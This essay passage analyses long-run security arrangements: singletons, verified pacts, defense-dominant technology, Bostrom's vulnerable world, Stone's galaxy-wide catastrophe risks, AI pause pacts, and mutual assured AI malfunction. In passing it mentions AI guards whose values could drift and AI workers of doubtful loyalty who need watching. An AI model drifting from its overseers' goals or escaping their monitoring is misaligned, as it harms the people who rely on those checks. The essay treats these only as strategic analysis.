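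A singleton could in principle keep reducing its risk by adding backup sites and guards and postponing any experiment that looks dangerous. A pact's risk is harder to keep reducing. If its members must renegotiate it every 20 years as weapons change, for example, and they succeed 95 percent of the time, the pact has about an even chance of lasting 270 years. But when a pact fails, its members usually go back to arming and can try again later, whereas a singleton's failure may be final. Where technology favors defense, the risk falls only if new discoveries keep favoring the defender, and no ruler or state can be sure that they will.

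### Dangers that nobody can deter

Most of the protection considered so far works by deterring an attacker or blocking an attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if technology made both impossible. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Nuclear bombs happen to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Physicists might instead have discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

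Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

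- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out highly illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The vulnerability could take several forms:

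| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
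| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even careful, cooperating users miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Easy mass destruction is the hardest case for a ruler who has already defeated every rival. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would have about 8,000 such people, and some of them would not mind dying. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how few attackers a future weapon would require. Suppose the number required lies somewhere in a range of six powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 percent of the range. If the range covers three powers of ten, the reduction is 10 percent.

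Bostrom concludes that general protection would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In one imagined system, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software reviews the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers, and other people and machines monitor those officers. At $140 per person, this would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1 percent of world output. Savings on ordinary crime might cover much of that.

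Surveillance at home does not stop governments from attacking one another, and Bostrom notes the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their populations. It also leaves everyone exposed if one country refuses to watch its citizens. Preventing both dangers therefore requires a world authority, which might keep nuclear weapons in case a member tried to break out of the arrangement. This authority need not be a full world government, and Bostrom says a single dominant superpower could fill the role in principle.

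Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball might be fatal, because governments would need years to build such a system and might get only days of warning. They could build it early and leave most of it switched off, but a future tyrant could switch it on. Bostrom discusses these drawbacks but doesn't say whether the protection would be worth them. Narrower measures would be cheaper and less dangerous. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make all synthetic DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine to make it. Bostrom, like Buterin, would also speed up protective technologies, though this doesn't help if no protection is possible.

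### When every settlement adds risk

Spreading into space protects a civilization from a bomb or an asteroid, but it might not protect it from dangers that start in one star system and spread through a galaxy. Jordan Stone (2025) considers several of these in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. The clearest example is *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and an extreme enough event might push a small region into a more stable one. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, without warning. Stone's other examples include self-copying weapons and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

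Stone thinks the most likely motive for starting such a catastrophe would be a wish to end an enormous amount of suffering. The threat of retaliation would not deter someone who wanted everything to end. If thousands or millions of independent societies could start one, even a tiny chance of each doing so in a given century would add up to near certainty that at least one would.

In a comment on the essay, Toby Ord pointed out that settling more places therefore has two opposite effects. Suppose each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle lost planets unless all of them fail in the same century. With n planets, and n not too large, the risk to the whole civilization per century is about

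0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000

| Settled planets | Chance of losing everything, per century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

The safest number of planets is six. Making the shared danger a thousand times less likely raises that number only to nine, because a few backup planets already remove nearly all the local risk. With six planets, the civilization has about a 7 percent chance of failing within a million years and almost no chance of lasting a billion, unless it also keeps reducing the shared danger.

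Ord chose these figures only to illustrate the argument, but they show a conflict between two ways of becoming safer. A controller that fears both a distant rival and a shared catastrophe may want millions of galaxies to keep up with the rival, but it also wants very few places where anyone could start the catastrophe. It might do both by taking the territory and leaving it without independent governments. Ord suggests that distant settlements could contain only machines collecting energy, or people living in virtual worlds with no control over anything outside. Ord also doubts that a larger population adds as much risk as more star systems do, because a well-run system can restrain its most reckless citizens.

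### Stone's remedies

Stone's follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), considers several ways to reduce the danger. One is to limit the resources anyone may own, so that nobody can gather enough energy to start the catastrophe. An enforcer with more resources would watch for violations. This could work against vacuum decay if causing it took the output of many stars, but not against a weapon that someone could build with few resources.

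The enforcer would be dangerous too. Suppose the catastrophe takes the output of 100 stars and nobody else may own more than 10. An enforcer with 50 stars could probably defeat any single violator without being able to cause the catastrophe. But ten owners could pool their stars to reach 100. To be sure of stopping them, the enforcer might need 100 stars of its own, enough to destroy everything by mistake or after a change of goals. Stone recognizes that the enforcer could become corrupt or its values could drift, and suggests that a council might oversee it.

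Societies could instead agree to act together against any society that exceeds the limit. Each would have a reason to, since none would want a neighbor to become dominant. This avoids relying on one enforcer, but it depends on billions of societies with different values continuing to support the rule. A few that rejected it could combine their resources before the others responded.

Jacob Watts proposed building monitors into every society's infrastructure. They would look only for preparations to cause a catastrophe, delete whatever else they saw, and alert others instead of acting themselves. Such a system would interfere much less with ordinary life than an armed enforcer. Stone pointed out its weakness, which is delay. Even between neighboring stars about four light-years apart, an alert and the response to it would take at least eight years in total. The monitor would have to detect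 the preparations long before anyone could act, or be able to stop them on the spot.

The last remedy is to have fewer independent actors, either by settling less territory or by using machines and virtual worlds as Ord suggests. Stone does not choose among the remedies, and notes that spending 90 percent of every star system's resources on protection would waste most of what makes the future worth having.

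### Are these dangers real?

The argument is strongest if catastrophes are physically possible, nobody can block them, and each society has an independent chance of causing one. All three conditions are uncertain. In the follow-up, Stone puts the probability that galaxy-wide dangers exist and could destroy a civilization at between 20 and 70 percent, "depending on the day."

Lukas Finnveden objected in the comments that physics might permit a more stable state of space without giving anyone a way to reach it. Physicists can calculate how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, for example, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. Finnveden also expects very capable AI to arrive well before interstellar settlement becomes common. People would then have time to plan, and could send AI monitors with the settlers to stop them doing anything catastrophic.

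In another comment, Michael St. Jules challenges the assumption that each society's risk is independent. If there is an 80 percent chance that nobody can trigger vacuum decay anywhere, the total risk from it cannot exceed 20 percent, even with a trillion settlements and a billion years. A long record of survival would also be some evidence that the danger was never real, although a society cannot learn from an attempt that destroys it.

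Advanced societies may also all refuse to take such risks if their values converge, either because they tend to reach the same moral conclusions or because they run on similar AI systems. But nearly identical systems could share a flaw, as copies of one AI guard could, so either almost none of them will start a catastrophe or almost all of them might. *Space settlement and the time of perils* adds that settlements safe from physical attack could still receive harmful AI systems or ideologies at the speed of light. Communicating more to preserve common values increases their exposure to this danger.

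Stone's argument therefore seems a good reason to settle the rules before sending out independent colonies, though it only weakly supports the claim that colonies will doom everyone. It still affects the demand for security, because a cautious controller cannot rule the danger out and would want to know what every powerful society was doing, including those with no wish to attack it.

### Each arrangement needs the others

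Defense-dominant technology makes this kind of oversight harder. If nobody can conquer a prepared star system, nobody can enter it to stop a dangerous experiment. Another commenter on Stone's essay, Aviel Parrack, raised a similar problem, that strong defenses would also keep rescuers out of societies that torture their inhabitants. Rivals that rely on such defenses would therefore need to agree on some rules before their defenses were complete. They would also have to agree on how to divide empty territory, or they might use up much of their resources racing for it.

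Such agreements would need monitoring and enforcement, and the cost could rise over time. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a pact to pause AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The pact can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs neither country more than it gains from the pause. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a breakout would take less and less time. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's paused systems at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years.

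In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive when the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months of the pause. Changes in the terms would move that date:

| Change in the pact | How long it can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

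One proposal that Gan discusses calls for a five-year pause, far longer than any of these. The figures depend on assumed benefits and on a scenario in which computing power doubles every six months, so they are not forecasts. They also leave out the military secrets that inspectors might learn. Still, monitoring that is sufficient in the first year could plausibly be too slow in the third, even if both countries obey every rule.

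A stronger enforcer could respond faster, but it would need internal checks, as any powerful army or AI guard does. Members might keep backup forces in case those checks failed, which would leave part of the old competition in place. Keeping these forces would preserve more of the members' independence but reduce their savings on arms.

### The danger of getting there

Trying to create a singleton could start a war, although the singleton itself might be very safe. So could building a shield that would let one country attack others without fear of retaliation. In Bostrom's example of a safe first strike, whichever side attacks first survives almost unharmed, so fear alone could push both sides to attack. Bostrom notes that American plans leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis until the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had secure second-strike forces. A shield could bring back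 the incentive to strike first even before it was finished.

Powell's condition for preventive war, Δ(1 − d) > d, gives a rough idea of the danger. Δ is how much a declining side's chance of winning will fall, and d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of winning today, and one starts a project that would reduce the other's chance to zero if it worked.

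| Chance that the project works | Expected loss in the rival's chance of winning | Attack is tempting if war would destroy less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 4.8% |
| 50% | 25 points | 20% |
| 100% | 50 points | 33% |

A nuclear war would destroy much more than a third of what either side valued, so the rival may prefer to accept a bad bargain. Because of the commitment problem, the builder cannot reliably offer a good one. For example, Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defense technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him. A large shift in power does not always lead to war. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it.

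A rival has more reason to respond with sabotage than with war because it would lose less. If the project would take away the rival's half of everything at stake and has a 2 percent chance of success, the rival's expected loss is 1 percent of the total. Sabotage that reliably stops the project is worthwhile if the rival would lose less than that by carrying it out. But sabotage can also escalate. Suppose it uses up 1 percent of the total and has a one in five chance of starting a war in which the saboteur loses its half. The saboteur's expected loss is then 11 percent, so sabotage is worthwhile only if the project has at least a 22 percent chance of working.

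*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a version of this threat for AI, called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one country seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, possibly bombing data centers. Each country would know this and hold back. The paper argues that AI projects are vulnerable enough for such a standoff to be possible already, and suggests that countries make it more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses.

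Critics doubt that threatening to attack a rival's AI project would work like nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but rivals may not know how close a laboratory is to a decisive advance, or agree on what counts as one. The developer could hide its work or spread it among many data centers. Nuclear deterrence also rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas here a government has to attack first, on uncertain evidence, because by the time it has better evidence it may be too late.

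Successful sabotage might only delay the project. Each country would then need to keep watching its rivals and be ready to sabotage them again, while protecting its own laboratories from sabotage. Mutual sabotage might give countries time to negotiate a verified pact, but without one it becomes another arrangement that requires them to keep guarding indefinitely.

A slower or shared transition would be less dangerous. If the same 50-point shift were spread over fifty yearly bargains, the two sides could adjust the terms each year, and war would be tempting only if it destroyed less than about 1 percent of what was at stake. Rivals could also create the singleton together and keep votes in it, or introduce equally good shields at the same time. Both plans require the same verification that made pacts hard, and rivals who build a singleton together would still have to prevent any one member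 from taking control just before it is finished.

### How the costs grow

Even after a safe transition, the three arrangements would cost different amounts to maintain. Suppose guarding takes 1 percent of an economy that then grows a thousandfold. If the cost stays fixed, its share of the economy falls to 0.001 percent. If the cost grows with the surface area of the territory while wealth grows with the volume, as with watching the border of a galaxy, the share falls to 0.1 percent. If the cost grows as fast as wealth, the share stays at 1 percent.

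| Arrangement | Likely guarding cost | What the estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Close to a fixed amount | The number of people, AI systems and settlements it has to watch does not grow with its wealth |
| Verified pact | A constant share, and a rising one if breakout gets faster | The members must monitor ordinary industry as well as weapons |
| Defense-dominant technology | A shrinking share for borders, and a small constant share for dodging attacks | No discovery helps attackers more than defenders |

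The estimate for a singleton is favorable mainly because a singleton has no rival to match. Guarding would still take up a constant share of its resources if AI workers of doubtful loyalty multiplied as fast as the economy grew, or if the singleton kept founding independent colonies that could each cause a catastrophe for all of them.

A pact can take less effort to verify if the banned weapons are few and easy to recognize. Economic growth, for example, did not give the superpowers many more missile silos to count. But when almost any data center or biology laboratory could hide a violation, the number of places to inspect grows with the economy. In Gan's model, each place may also need closer inspection as technology improves.

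Defense could take an almost fixed amount of resources where its returns are exponential, as with adding bits to a cryptographic key that has no hidden weakness. In the contest model, a defender whose rival keeps matching its wealth instead spends a constant share of that wealth on defense, which was 9 percent even when defense had a ninefold advantage. With an advantage closer to a million to one, like the one estimated for deflecting projectiles between galaxies, the share would be too small to matter, unless the rival found another way to attack.

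Most controllers would have several of these costs at once, and a small cost that grows with wealth eventually exceeds a large one that doesn't. If a singleton initially spends 0.9 percent of its income on fixed defenses and 0.1 percent on watching a population of AI workers that grows with its wealth, the defenses are nine times as expensive at first. After a thousandfold increase in wealth, watching the workers costs more than a hundred times as much as the defenses.
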